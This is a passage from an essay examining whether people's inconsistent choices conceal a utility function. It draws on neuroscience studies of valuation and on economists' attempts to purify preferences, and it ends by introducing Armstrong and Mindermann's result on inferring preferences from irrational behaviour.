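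| Task | δ | Even offer (25 and 25) | Selfish offer (40 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1.10 | 25 | 24.4 |
| Rating | 1.60 | 25 | 28.5 |
| Squeezing | 1.98 | 25 | 29.8 |

A person with these average numbers would choose the even offer but rate the selfish one higher and squeeze harder for it. Two tasks can therefore share a formula and nearly all of their rankings but still rank particular pairs of offers differently.

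Larger disagreements appear elsewhere. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students priced long shots above the safer bets they had chosen. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* reports that rats, monkeys and people often give incompatible valuations when experimenters switch between testing how much they will give up for a single option and testing which of several options they will take. Redish, Schultheiss and Carter, in *The Computational Complexity of Valuation and Motivational Forces in Decision-Making Processes*, think that different methods engage different decision-making systems. They regard how these systems produce a single action as one of the field's most important open questions.

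### Desires or comparisons

The philosopher Armin Schulz asks whether the basic states behind our choices are desires, each with its own strength, or comparisons between options. The question matters whichever brain regions are involved. If the basic states are desires, Nora might want soup to degree 7, curry to degree 5 and pasta to degree 3, and she prefers soup to curry because 7 is greater than 5. If they are comparisons, her preference for soup over curry is itself a basic state and doesn't derive from separate strengths of desire.

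If Nora has desires with strengths and always takes what she wants most, her choices at any one moment must be transitive, because "greater than" is transitive. If she instead chooses by comparing options with each other, her choices may happen to be transitive, but they could also form a cycle.

The guarantee also requires the strength of each desire to stay the same whatever the alternative is. Suppose soup had a strength of 7 and pasta 6, while curry had a strength of 5 beside pasta but 8 beside soup. Nora would then prefer soup to pasta, pasta to curry, and curry to soup. Neurons whose response to an option depends on the alternative could produce such a cycle if they determined choices. If strengths varied only from one moment to the next, her ranking could change but would be transitive at each moment, as in Regenwetter and colleagues' mixture model.

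There is some support for both desires and comparisons, since that model fits most of the choice data, but people also tend to compare options feature by feature, which produces the cycles that Tversky predicted. The answer may also depend on what people are choosing between. Nora has eaten soup hundreds of times and could well have learned how much she wants it, but few people have had the opportunity to learn how much they want a 10-in-24 chance of winning $4.25.

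## The objection that desire and inconsistency have the same source

Muehlhauser's proposal treats inconsistent choices as the result of habits and reflexes interfering with people's desires. Critics reply that the desires and the interference have the same source.

1. A person's desires are whatever their valuation machinery (the brain processes that assign value to options) produces.
2. The same machinery produces their inconsistent choices.
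3. Nothing in the machinery marks some of its outputs as real desires and others as errors.
4. So the fact that people have desires gives no reason to think that a utility function lies behind their choices.

In the coffee mug experiment, students valued a mug at about $7 if they owned it and about $3 if they didn't. An owner's wish to keep the mug is clearly a desire, and it seems to come from the same process that makes the price depend on ownership. If we treat the effect of ownership as an error and remove it, we also remove some of the desire, and it is unclear how much we should remove.

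The argument shows only that wanting things does not establish that a person has a utility function, a measure of how much she wants each of them. It does not show that people have no utility function, and other evidence, such as the high consistency scores in the budget experiments, could still support one.

The first premise is close to a definition, but it needs qualifying because desires usually last. Nora wants soup even while she is asleep, and a burst of brain activity that lasts half a second and never recurs is hardly a desire. Critics can accept this and count only lasting or repeatable outputs as desires, though the concession matters when the inconsistency is random. Advocates of preference purification deny the third premise, since they hope to separate the errors from the desires. The second premise is a claim about the brain that experimenters can test.

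### Inconsistency in the scanner

In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) gave 33 people in a brain scanner 108 budget decisions like Tom's. Nobody's choices satisfied the revealed-preference axiom, but the violations were small. By Afriat's measure, the median person wasted 3.6 per cent of the budget, compared with 52 per cent for simulated people who chose at random.

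Afriat's index gives one score per person, but the researchers wanted a score for each choice so that they could see what the brain was doing during inconsistent ones. They fitted a utility function to each person's choices. For every choice, they worked out the smallest budget that would have bought something equally good according to that function. If someone spends 100 tokens when 90 would have done as well, the waste is 10 per cent. The researchers averaged the squares of these percentages over all the person's choices. To score a single choice, they left it out and repeated the whole calculation. The difference between the two averages shows how much that choice added to the person's inconsistency.

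Three regions were more active during more inconsistent choices: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the posterior cingulate cortex further back. Activity in all three also rose with the value of the chosen option. In 24 of the 33 people, activity in at least one patch of brain tracked both inconsistency and value, although the researchers used a lenient threshold to find these patches. Activity in an area that handles early vision, which they included as a check, did not track inconsistency.

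Kurtz-David and colleagues use noise to explain why regions that compute value are more active when a person chooses badly. In a simplified version of their model, suppose that soup is worth 4 to Nora and curry 2, and that each dish independently has a one-in-ten chance of a random surge that adds 3 to its value. She picks curry only when curry surges and soup doesn't, and the winning value is then 5. When she picks soup, the winning value is usually 4 and occasionally 7, for an average of about 4.3. So the value signal for the dish she chooses is higher, on average, when she chooses the worse one. A dish worth even less to her would need a larger surge to win. This explanation requires the noise to be lopsided, with rare large surges, as recordings of neurons often show.

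A slip of the hand could also make choices inconsistent. To check, the researchers asked people to aim for a marked point on the screen, and separately for a stated pair of numbers. The size of people's misses did not correlate significantly with how inconsistent their choices were. The researchers also cite another study that traced 89 per cent of departures from the best choice to errors in working out value, and the rest to errors in seeing the options or carrying out the choice.

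This is decent evidence for the second premise, but a correlation leaves other explanations open. The anterior cingulate cortex also responds to difficulty, so its activity might be a reaction to a hard choice rather than the cause of a bad one. The result held when the researchers controlled for difficulty, but their measure may not capture everything that makes a choice hard. Each point in a brain scan also covers a huge number of neurons, so a reliable group and an erratic group could lie side by side and look like one.

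I would be more worried about the measure of inconsistency—

or so a sceptical economist might say. It counts a choice as inconsistent if the choice departs from the fitted utility function, and the researchers took that function from one family of formulas. Someone with perfectly consistent preferences that no formula in the family described would still score badly. A second family gave the same results, which helps a little. But when the researchers used measures that assume no formula, they found no correlation with brain activity. They blame a lack of variation, since leaving out one choice left the count of violations unchanged in 73 per cent of cases. That is plausible, but it means that the main result concerns departures from a particular kind of utility function.

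### When the region is damaged

Damage to a brain region can show more about its role than a scan can. If the ventromedial frontal lobe only added errors to values that other regions had computed, people with damage there should choose more consistently than people without it. Yu and colleagues compared 13 people with such damage with 20 healthy people and 10 who had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. The people with ventromedial damage went against their own overall rankings in about 10 per cent of one-off choices, compared with 6 per cent for the healthy group.

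The choices of the 13 people with ventromedial frontal damage nevertheless fitted transitive preferences. In 39 tests, none of them significantly violated the mixture model, which allows a person's ranking to change between choices. All the significant violations came from people whose ventromedial frontal lobes were intact. A second model gave similar results. It treats a decision as evidence building up towards a threshold, with random jitter along the way, and the 13 differed from the healthy group only in having more jitter.

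So the region seems to help keep valuations steady. This supports the critics in one way, because it means that removing the region wouldn't remove the inconsistency. But it also suggests that there are valuations for the region to steady, which counts against them.

Random choices would also pass the mixture-model test, but these patients did not choose at random. Even the four with unusually many cycles chose their overall favourite over their least favourite at least 80 per cent of the time in ten of their twelve sets of choices. A more awkward finding is that people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes also went against their own rankings in about 9 per cent of choices, more often than healthy people did. This result, which Yu and colleagues had not expected, suggests that other regions may also help keep choices consistent.

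They also mention that the region might help people remember and repeat their earlier choices. If so, it would make choices more consistent without producing the values behind them, and the second premise would have less support.

### Values that depend on the surroundings

Systematic changes in value are a better example for the critics than random variation, and there is evidence that the way the brain represents value produces these changes too.

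The senses work largely by comparison. A white page sends far more light to the eye in sunshine than indoors, but it looks white in both places because cells in the retina respond to brightness relative to a local average, which serves as a reference point. People may judge value similarly. *Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) describes an experiment in which hungry people stated the most they would pay for each of 30 snacks. They then bid repeatedly on only their ten least valued or ten most valued snacks before bidding on the full set again. After the least valued snacks, they bid about 10 per cent more than before for the same food, and after the most valued snacks they bid less. The change faded over the next few dozen bids.

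Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues found a related effect with money in *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference* (2016). Twenty-one people chose repeatedly between a sure sum and an even chance of doubling it or getting nothing. In some blocks the sums ran from £1 to £5 and in others from £2 to £6, so £3 appeared in both. People who gambled more when the sum was large tended to gamble more on £3 in the lower range, while those who gambled more when the sum was small tended to gamble less on it. Both groups treated £3 as a larger sum when the other sums were smaller.

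People might equally have valued a sum more when it appeared among larger ones, as diners may think better of a dish because it comes from a good restaurant. The statistical evidence is modest, and the effects in the two groups cancelled out, so the average amount of gambling was about the same in both ranges. But activity in the midbrain, which contains many dopamine neurons, changed more with the range in people whose choices changed more. *Neural processes mediating contextual influences on human choice behaviour* (2016) reports the same link when the range changed quickly.

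### Dividing by the alternatives

The best-known theory of how the brain makes such comparisons is divisive normalisation, which neuroscientists first applied to vision. In its simplest form, the response to an option is the option's value divided by a constant plus the total value of everything on offer:

response to A = *v*(A) / (*M* + *v*(A) + *v*(B) + …).

Take two options worth 10 and 9, set *M* at 1, and then add a third option worth 8.

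| | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the option worth 10 | 10/20 = 0.500 | 10/28 = 0.357 |
| Response to the option worth 9 | 9/20 = 0.450 | 9/28 = 0.321 |
| Response to the option worth 8 | | 8/28 = 0.286 |
| Gap between the best two | 0.050 | 0.036 |

The best option still gets the largest response, but its lead is smaller, so noise can more easily reverse the order. If the gap varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best option beats the second-best 84 per cent of the time without the third option and 76 per cent of the time with it. An option the person never takes could therefore change how they choose between the other two.

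Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported this effect in humans and monkeys in 2013, but other researchers have had trouble finding it. *How does value distract?* (Summerfield and Dumbalska, 2020) describes a careful attempt by Gluth and colleagues to repeat the human experiment with more than 100 people and the original team's help. In their experiment, the third option's value made no difference to how accurately people chose between the other two. A valuable third option did slow people down, perhaps because it held their attention. But attention doesn't explain the monkeys' choices well, since the monkeys responded about ten times faster than the humans and were even more prone to the effect. Glimcher cites a reanalysis in which most of the people in a failed replication did show the effect, though weakly.

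Other results are just as hard to reconcile. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018) reports that a different experiment with third options failed to replicate, and that the effects went in the opposite direction. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) finds that in data from three sites, a better third option worsens people's choices in some conditions and improves them in others. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) reports that stimulating the parietal cortex disrupted the harmful effect, so that effect may well have a basis in the brain.

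Researchers also dispute where normalisation happens. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports it in monkeys' frontal lobes. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that there is little evidence of it from the brain's valuation regions, and that the theory doesn't fit the values people learn by trial and error. Rigoli and colleagues' data also fitted a model that subtracts a reference amount better than one that divides by it. The general idea that the brain values things by comparison is therefore better supported than the normalisation formula.

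Even if the formula is right, it gives the critics only limited support, because dividing every value by the same positive number can't change their order. Options worth 10, 9 and 8 keep their ranking on any menu. Glimcher acknowledges that the basic model cannot produce a clear reversal of preference. On this model, a person could have a stable ranking but make more mistakes when there are many options.

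More elaborate versions can produce reversals. Landry and Webb (2017), in *Pairwise Normalization*, apply the division to each feature of each pair of options. Imagine someone who rates three flats like this:

| | Size | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Flat C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In a simple version of the rule, a flat's score on each feature is its share of the pair's combined rating. Against B, flat A gets 3/5 for size, 1/4 for light and 2/3 for quiet, which adds up to 1.52. B gets the remaining 1.48, so A wins. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A. The choices form a cycle, even though each flat's ratings add up to 6. A brain that worked this way would have no single number for what a flat was worth. But lasting cycles are rare in choice experiments, so either people seldom choose like this or they seldom meet options so evenly matched.

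### Why a brain might work this way

Glimcher argues that context-dependent valuation is part of an efficient design, rather than just a defect we might hope to correct for to find the real values underneath. A person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, of which the brain uses about 400. A brain ten times as precise, if it also used ten times as much energy, would need another 3,600. Always picking the best chocolate bar wouldn't be worth having to eat nearly three times as much. On this view, natural selection favoured brains that were not fully consistent, because the benefits of more precision didn't justify the extra energy.

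When precision is limited, it is best concentrated on the values one usually encounters. Glimcher compares two imaginary neurons, both somewhat erratic. The first neuron's firing rate rises evenly with the size of the reward, and when it fires at half its maximum rate, the reward could be anywhere from 20 to 43. The second neuron's firing rate rises steeply around the most common rewards, and at half its maximum rate the reward must be between 13 and 17. The second neuron is much better at telling ordinary rewards apart but worse with unusual ones. If the ordinary rewards change, the steep part has to move, and until it does, the animal will misjudge what things are worth. This would explain the snack bids.

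*A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (2012) likewise treats context effects as a natural result of the physical limits of neurons.

The energy argument makes it plausible that perfect consistency would not be worth the energy it required. Showing that human brains strike the best balance between consistency and energy use is much harder, because we would need to know what choices our ancestors faced and how much their mistakes harmed them. Glimcher's open questions include what range of choices people face and how efficient normalisation is.

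If Glimcher is right, the distortions come from the same process as the valuations, and nobody could remove them without losing something else. This supports the critics' second premise but creates a problem for their conclusion, because a process can be efficient only relative to some goal. Glimcher thinks that people maximise a long-run average value, with limited precision, which would mean that a stable quantity lies behind their inconsistent choices.

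But this quantity may not be a utility function. The normalisation formula turns stable values into context-dependent ones. For a monkey choosing between amounts of one juice, the input could be the number of drops, which is a fact about the juice and not about what the monkey wants. For Hannah, who is choosing between law and music, the inputs would have to be on a common scale before the division began, so the formula can't be evidence that she has such a scale.

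### Noise, context and conflict

The common-source argument fails when the inconsistency is noise. A bathroom scale whose reading varies by half a kilo produces its good and bad readings by the same mechanism, and we can still average them to estimate a person's weight. Kurtz-David and colleagues' study provides some of the best evidence that value and inconsistency share a source, but in its model each option has a fixed value, to which the brain adds random variation. The fixed values rank the options consistently, and the researchers estimated a utility function for every volunteer.

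Critics may reply that the researchers merely assumed those functions. But the assumption was reasonable for a single kind of question over a short period, because the volunteers wasted little by a measure that assumes no particular formula. Critics who count only lasting outputs of the machinery as desires also cannot count each random surge as one.

Averaging does not help with context-dependence. If someone values a mug at $7 whenever they own it and $3 whenever they don't, their average is $5 if they own it half the time and $6 if they own it three quarters of the time. Nothing in the brain makes one of these proportions the right one. The brain produces both prices consistently, so neither is a random departure from the other. The argument is strongest here because no single scale fits both prices and we have no reason to call either one an error.

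Distortions that fade are less clear-cut. The snack bidders' prices returned roughly to their earlier levels, which are arguably the normal ones. But the bidders had formed those earlier prices by seeing all 30 snacks, so those prices also came from a particular context.

Conflict between systems raises doubts about the second premise. If a patient system and an impulsive system take turns controlling what a person does, each could be consistent, and the inconsistency would come from the switching. Glimcher thinks the evidence is against this explanation of impatience. In an early scanning study, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to immediate rewards but apparently not to delayed ones, which made them look like an impulsive system. When later researchers made the delayed rewards larger, the same regions responded to those too. As the delay increased, their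 activity declined along much the same curve as the values implied by people's choices.

A common formula for such a curve is

value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay).

With *k* at 0.1 per day, £20 today is worth 20 and £30 in ten days is worth 15, so the person takes the £20. Thirty days earlier, the same two payments were worth 5 and 6, so the person preferred the £30. One valuation process is enough to produce both the earlier preference for the £30 and the later choice of the £20, as the critics claim.

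The scans do not rule out separate systems, since several systems could send their values to the same regions. The rats that kept pressing the lever after the cheese had made them ill seem to have had a stored value that conflicted with a planned one. In cases like that, the critics are wrong about the source, but their conclusion may still be right. Two consistent systems would give a person two utility functions, and we would still need a reason to treat one of them as the person's own.

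### Eyesight and its errors

The best reply to the common-source argument is that a mechanism can have a function and sometimes fail at it. A straight stick looks bent where it enters water, even though we see it with the same eyes and brain that usually show us the shapes of sticks correctly. The illusion doesn't mean that the stick has no shape or that eyesight isn't for seeing. Similarly, the valuation machinery might function to track what a person really wants, and inconsistent choices might be its failures.

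This reply shows that a common source is not enough to establish the conclusion. But we can tell when vision gets the stick wrong by taking it out of the water, because the stick's shape doesn't depend on how it looks. If desires are whatever the valuation machinery produces, there is no separate object to compare them with, so anyone who uses this reply has to say what determines the function of desire.

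Natural selection offers one standard for judging whether a desire is faulty. The standard is independent of what anyone happens to choose, but it is the wrong one for working out what people want. Hearts are for pumping blood because that is why selection preserved them, and our ancestors' desires for food, warmth and company presumably helped them to leave descendants. By the same standard, a couple who use contraception because they want no more children might have faulty desires, however consistent and considered those desires are. Reproductive success might explain why people came to have desires, but we could not use it to measure how much this couple wants a third child.

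Pleasure is a more attractive answer. If the function of wanting is to get us things we will like, the cocaine users who kept pressing for a dose they called worthless were mistaken in wanting it. That seems right for addiction but wrong for someone who wants to know whether they have an incurable disease and expects the answer to make them miserable. Pleasure may also depend on comparison, as prices do, in which case it would not provide a steady scale.

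The eyesight reply works best for bodily needs. Thirst helps keep the amount of water in the body within a narrow range, and a doctor can check that amount. Thirst misleads someone who is still thirsty after drinking plenty, roughly as our eyes mislead us about the stick. However, a standard for thirst and another for hunger don't determine how much bread a glass of water is worth, let alone how either compares with an afternoon with one's sister. A utility function needs those rates of exchange, and they are what people are inconsistent about.

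For most other wants, the person who has them is the only obvious judge of whether they reflect a desire or an error. An owner who learns that other people value the same mug at $3 may decide that asking $7 was silly, or that fondness for the mug makes $7 fair. But that judgment comes from the same brain as the two prices, and it may depend on whether the owner is holding the mug at the time.

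## Whether consistent preferences can be recovered from inconsistent choices

Economists judging a policy can't wait for everyone it affects to decide which of their own conflicting choices were errors. Many instead try to reconstruct the consistent preferences a person would supposedly have without their errors, a method called preference purification. If it works, someone whose choices fit no utility function may still have one, and other people can find it.

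The term "preference purification" comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, but the best-known example is in *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take the food at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, and Thaler and Sunstein advise her to choose the layout that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". By this they must mean the choices customers would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, since customers' actual choices change with the layout. The advice helps the director only if those ideal choices don't change with the layout too.

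Purification is sometimes easy. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the practice but accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies often sell the same product on different tariffs, and many customers fail to find the cheapest. We can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less, because price gives an objective ranking of otherwise identical tariffs. There is no such ranking of a mug against $5, or an apple against a chocolate bar.

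### Keeping the rankings that never change

One cautious procedure discards every ranking that depends on irrelevant circumstances. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe each decision by the options on offer and an "ancillary condition". This is a feature of the situation, such as the layout of a counter, that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Under their rule, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never take the second when the first is available.

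Suppose that Joe, a customer in the cafeteria, chooses as follows.

| On offer | Cake at the front | Fruit at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and crisps | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and crisps | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Cake | Fruit |

Joe never takes crisps when he could have cake or fruit, so the rule ranks both above crisps. It doesn't rank cake against fruit, because he chooses whichever is at the front. He isn't indifferent between them, since he would pay a little extra for the one at the front. Similarly, if someone values a mug at $7 as its owner and at $3 as a chooser, the rule ranks the mug above $2 and below $8, but doesn't rank it against $5.

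This rule can never produce a cycle. Suppose each option in a group unambiguously beat the next, and the last beat the first. A person offered the whole group could not take any of them, because they never take an option when one that beats it is available. But people offered a menu do take something. Maurice, for example, picks Rome over the mountains, home over Rome, and the mountains over home. If he picks Rome when offered all three, home no longer unambiguously beats Rome, because he has taken Rome when he could have stayed at home. Rome still beats the mountains, and the mountains still beat home. This removes the cycle, but his preferences are still not transitive, because Rome would also have to beat home, and he stays at home when those are the only two options.

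Bernheim and Rangel argue that it would be useless to a planner to treat a snack chosen when hungry as a different thing from the same snack chosen after lunch, even though doing so would remove the inconsistency when someone orders differently at the two times. Someone buying Joe a car can ask whether he would pick a red one or a green one, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. But nobody else can choose "a snack that Joe chooses when hungry" for him.

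Bernheim and Rangel also let the planner ignore some choices, such as those a person made when confused. Ignoring a choice is harder to justify in other cases. If someone orders fruit a week ahead and then takes chocolate on the day, one observer may trust the earlier choice because temptation was absent, and another may trust the later choice because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel think the choices alone can't show which observer is right, so they keep both choices and leave the snacks unranked.

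They don't claim to uncover hidden preferences. In their view, choices guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". The rule therefore helps least when people's choices are least consistent. They acknowledge that if a theory covered every conceivable condition, choices might conflict so often that they would be almost useless as a guide.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

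A more ambitious procedure tries to produce a complete utility function. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) consider cases in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers don't fit expected utility. Because the doctor can't point out the conflicts and ask the patient again, Bleichrodt and colleagues propose correcting the answers.

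The procedure relies on cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's model of how people choose between gambles, in which people respond to a probability *p* as if it were a different number, the decision weight *w*(*p*). They also give losses more weight than gains. The procedure estimates these distortions together with the patient's utilities, then keeps the utilities and replaces the distorted weights with the true probabilities.

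Suppose the patient said that living with a bad heart was exactly as good as an operation with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, the usual calibration gives the bad heart a utility of 0.9. But if the patient's other answers show that they give a 90 per cent chance a weight of only 0.75, the corrected utility is 0.75. If the operation now available has an 85 per cent chance of success, its expected utility is 0.85, so the doctor should operate if the bad heart's utility is 0.75 but not if it is 0.9.

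Some evidence suggests that the correction captures something stable. Researchers can measure utilities by adjusting the odds of a gamble until a person values it as much as a guaranteed outcome, as in this example, or by adjusting the guaranteed outcome instead. The two methods should give the same utilities, but their results systematically differ. In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their correction removed the discrepancy.

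But this doesn't show that the weights are errors. The patient in effect said in the survey that an 85 per cent chance was not good enough, and the doctor operates anyway on the ground that the patient didn't mean it.

Infante and colleagues make this objection by applying the procedure to Savage's version of the Allais choices. We can put numbers on their argument. Let $2,500,000 have a utility of 1, $500,000 a utility of 0.8, and nothing a utility of 0. Suppose the person gives a 99 per cent chance a weight of 0.91, an 11 per cent chance 0.20 and a 10 per cent chance 0.19, while certainty has its full weight of 1. Gamble 2 offers a 99 per cent chance of at least $500,000, including a 10 per cent chance of the top prize, so its value to this person is

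0.19 × 1 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 0.8 = 0.77.

| | Value with decision weights | Value with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gamble 2: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% of $500,000 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Gamble 3: 11% chance of $500,000 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Gamble 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The decision weights produce the Allais pattern. The corrected values favour Gamble 2 and Gamble 4, so purification implies that this person should give up the certain $500,000. Savage had the same pattern but resolved it by keeping Gamble 1 and switching from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

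Infante and colleagues ask where the error in the original choices lies. Mistaking a 1 per cent chance for a 9 per cent chance would be an error, but the experimenter has just told the person that the chance is 1 per cent, and the person would repeat the right number if asked. The person chooses as if they had false beliefs about the odds only when compared with someone who maximises expected utility. Expected-utility theory may approximate people's choices without describing how they reach them, in which case a departure from it need not be an error in reasoning.

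### The agent inside

According to Infante and colleagues, both the cafeteria director who follows *Nudge* and the doctor are looking for an inner rational agent, a consistent chooser surrounded by a psychological shell that gives it poor information and interferes with its decisions. Purification is the attempt to see through the shell. Their later reply to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), objects that purification assumes everybody can form context-free preferences by correct reasoning, although nobody has explained how this capacity works. It doesn't accuse economists of literally believing in an inner agent.

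Behavioural economists explain people's inconsistencies in psychological detail, but Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much. In the cafeteria, a prominent cake attracts Joe's attention, so he gives more weight to how it will taste, and the same process favours the fruit when the fruit is prominent. This explains both choices, and calling one of them correct adds nothing to the explanation.

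A defender could identify the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, which is slow and reflective, and the shell with System 1, which is fast and automatic. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved as an addition to a system that could already produce reasonably successful actions. It may only help with difficult problems, and we have no reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own. The same doubt applies to Muehlhauser's hidden utility function.

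### SuperReasoner

Even a perfect reasoner might lack context-free preferences. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, and knows every published fact. On the account in *Nudge*, SuperReasoner's choices show what Joe really prefers. But SuperReasoner, like Joe, might take the cake more often when it is at the front, and then his choices would not show whether Joe prefers the cake regardless of where it is placed.

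SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula combined these facts into a ranking, he could apply it instantly, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Suppose it doesn't, and his reasons leave cake and fruit unranked. He still has Joe's feelings, including an inclination to take whatever is at the front. He has not concluded that the other food is better, so acting on this inclination breaks no rule of sound reasoning. His choice may therefore depend on the layout, just as Joe's does.

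Requiring a rational person to have complete preferences doesn't help the cafeteria director. If SuperReasoner's reasons didn't settle which option he preferred, he would have to settle it arbitrarily. The director can't find out which way an imaginary person would have made an arbitrary decision, and even if she could, it wouldn't be a decision Joe had made.

The argument shows that context-dependent choices can be free of error, but not how often they are. It doesn't apply to the energy customers' choices, where SuperReasoner would find the lowest price. It is most convincing when the options are good in different ways, as Hannah's two careers are.

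Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of this and presents the problem as a dilemma. If the purified preferences are already in the person's mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible for people who make the Allais choices. If they are only the preferences the person would have under ideal conditions, they may be irrelevant to what the person wants now. For example, someone who already knew every published fact would have no wish to read and learn, but that doesn't justify closing the library to people who lack that knowledge.

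Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's rule escapes the dilemma, although Infante and colleagues group it with the other procedures. On her account, people have fairly basic desires about features such as taste, health and cost, and form an overall preference from them only when they have to choose. If Joe picks cake over crisps under every layout, his desires probably favour cake. If his choice between cake and fruit changes with the layout, his desires may be too imprecise to rank them, and neither choice has to be a mistake. This is a good defence of the rule and needs no inner agent, but accepting it means giving up on finding a utility function that covers both cake and fruit.

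### The regretted sugar binge

Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. He describes someone who cares about their health and appearance and deeply regrets their occasional sugar binges. From this we can infer that health and appearance matter more to them than sweets do, and so that they would choose fruit over cake if they were free of certain flaws. We don't have to suppose that anything inside them has weighed the considerations and reached this verdict.

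In their reply, Infante and colleagues drop the word "binge", which they consider loaded, and describe Joe in more detail. He cares about his health, but also about small pleasures such as a creamy cake when he is hungry. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks one can be a slave to them. In the cafeteria, he balances these concerns and takes the cake. Later, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in the mirror, he balances them differently and regrets it. But if he had brought too little money and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted not having the cake while he was still in the cafeteria.

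To say that Joe really prefers fruit, we would have to trust his judgement at the mirror over his judgement at the counter. Asking him which judgement better represents his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where we ask him. Infante and colleagues conclude that Hausman has unknowingly reintroduced the inner agent, as a capacity for context-free judgement that Joe is supposed to have wherever he is.

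This Joe differs slightly from the person Hausman described, however. Someone who enters the cafeteria wanting to avoid cake, regrets eating it, and never regrets eating fruit gives us much better evidence of a mistake than someone who sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes the fruit. Hausman's inference is reasonable for the first person but not for the second, and many people are probably somewhere in between. Even for the first person, it only ranks two foods. A utility function would also need to specify how much enjoyment would make up for a given loss of health.

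### Tidying up a person's attitudes

The philosopher Lukas Beck has since developed a version of purification that explicitly avoids an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which requires people to form their attitudes by the right process, such as sound reasoning, from structural rationality, an idea John Broome developed. People are structurally rational if their attitudes fit together, however they came to have them. Beck thinks the inner agent belongs to the procedural idea. He defines a person's purified preferences as those they would have if they met all the requirements of structural rationality and their attitudes otherwise stayed as close as possible to their actual ones.

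One such requirement concerns means and ends. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to him. Rationality then requires him to intend to choose fruit. If he intends to choose cake, we can make him rational by replacing that one intention. This does not require that some part of Joe already prefers fruit, and he might need a friend to point out the conflict.

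Beck admits that the purified preferences in this version are hypothetical, unlike those of a real inner agent, so it is unclear why satisfying them should be good for the actual Joe. He answers that they are evidence of what is good for Joe. He takes this view from Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, who hold that a person's preferences are a good guide to their welfare if they are informed, consistent and about that welfare, even though welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them. Beck has to add that the purified preferences are also a good guide to the actual Joe's welfare, which seems plausible in many cases. But this answer supports using a utility function to advise Joe, not the claim that he has one.

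There may also be several equally close ways to make someone consistent. Joe would be just as consistent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy and ate the cake. Beck replies that dropping this intention might create conflicts elsewhere in Joe's attitudes, and that if it doesn't, we can break the tie using the common knowledge that health is usually good for people. This tiebreaker may well give good advice, but it is based on what is good for people in general rather than on what Joe wants.

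Maurice shows how serious this problem can be. We can remove his cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences.

| Preference we reverse | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Rome over the mountains | Mountains, home, Rome |
| Home over Rome | Rome, mountains, home |
| The mountains over home | Home, Rome, mountains |

Each repair changes one preference and puts a different holiday first. Unless some of Maurice's preferences matter more to him than others, the repairs are equally close to his original preferences, so closeness gives us no reason to choose one holiday over another.

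Beck also acknowledges that closeness is hard to measure. Someone who believes that there are fewer than nine planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than eleven, and fewer than 198, and it isn't clear whether these count as one belief or several. Beck suggests counting the changes we would have to make instead of the attitudes they affect. This may work when few attitudes are involved, but Maurice's three repairs would still tie.

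### The same behaviour, opposite wants

A theorem from AI research generalizes this difficulty. Engineers who want machines to serve human goals have tried to infer those goals from people's behavior, usually by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without assuming how rational people are.

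They divide a person into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, and so plays the role of a utility function. A planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and wants to find the pair for which

*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour.

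Joe takes either the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front. Every row of this table is consistent with his choices.
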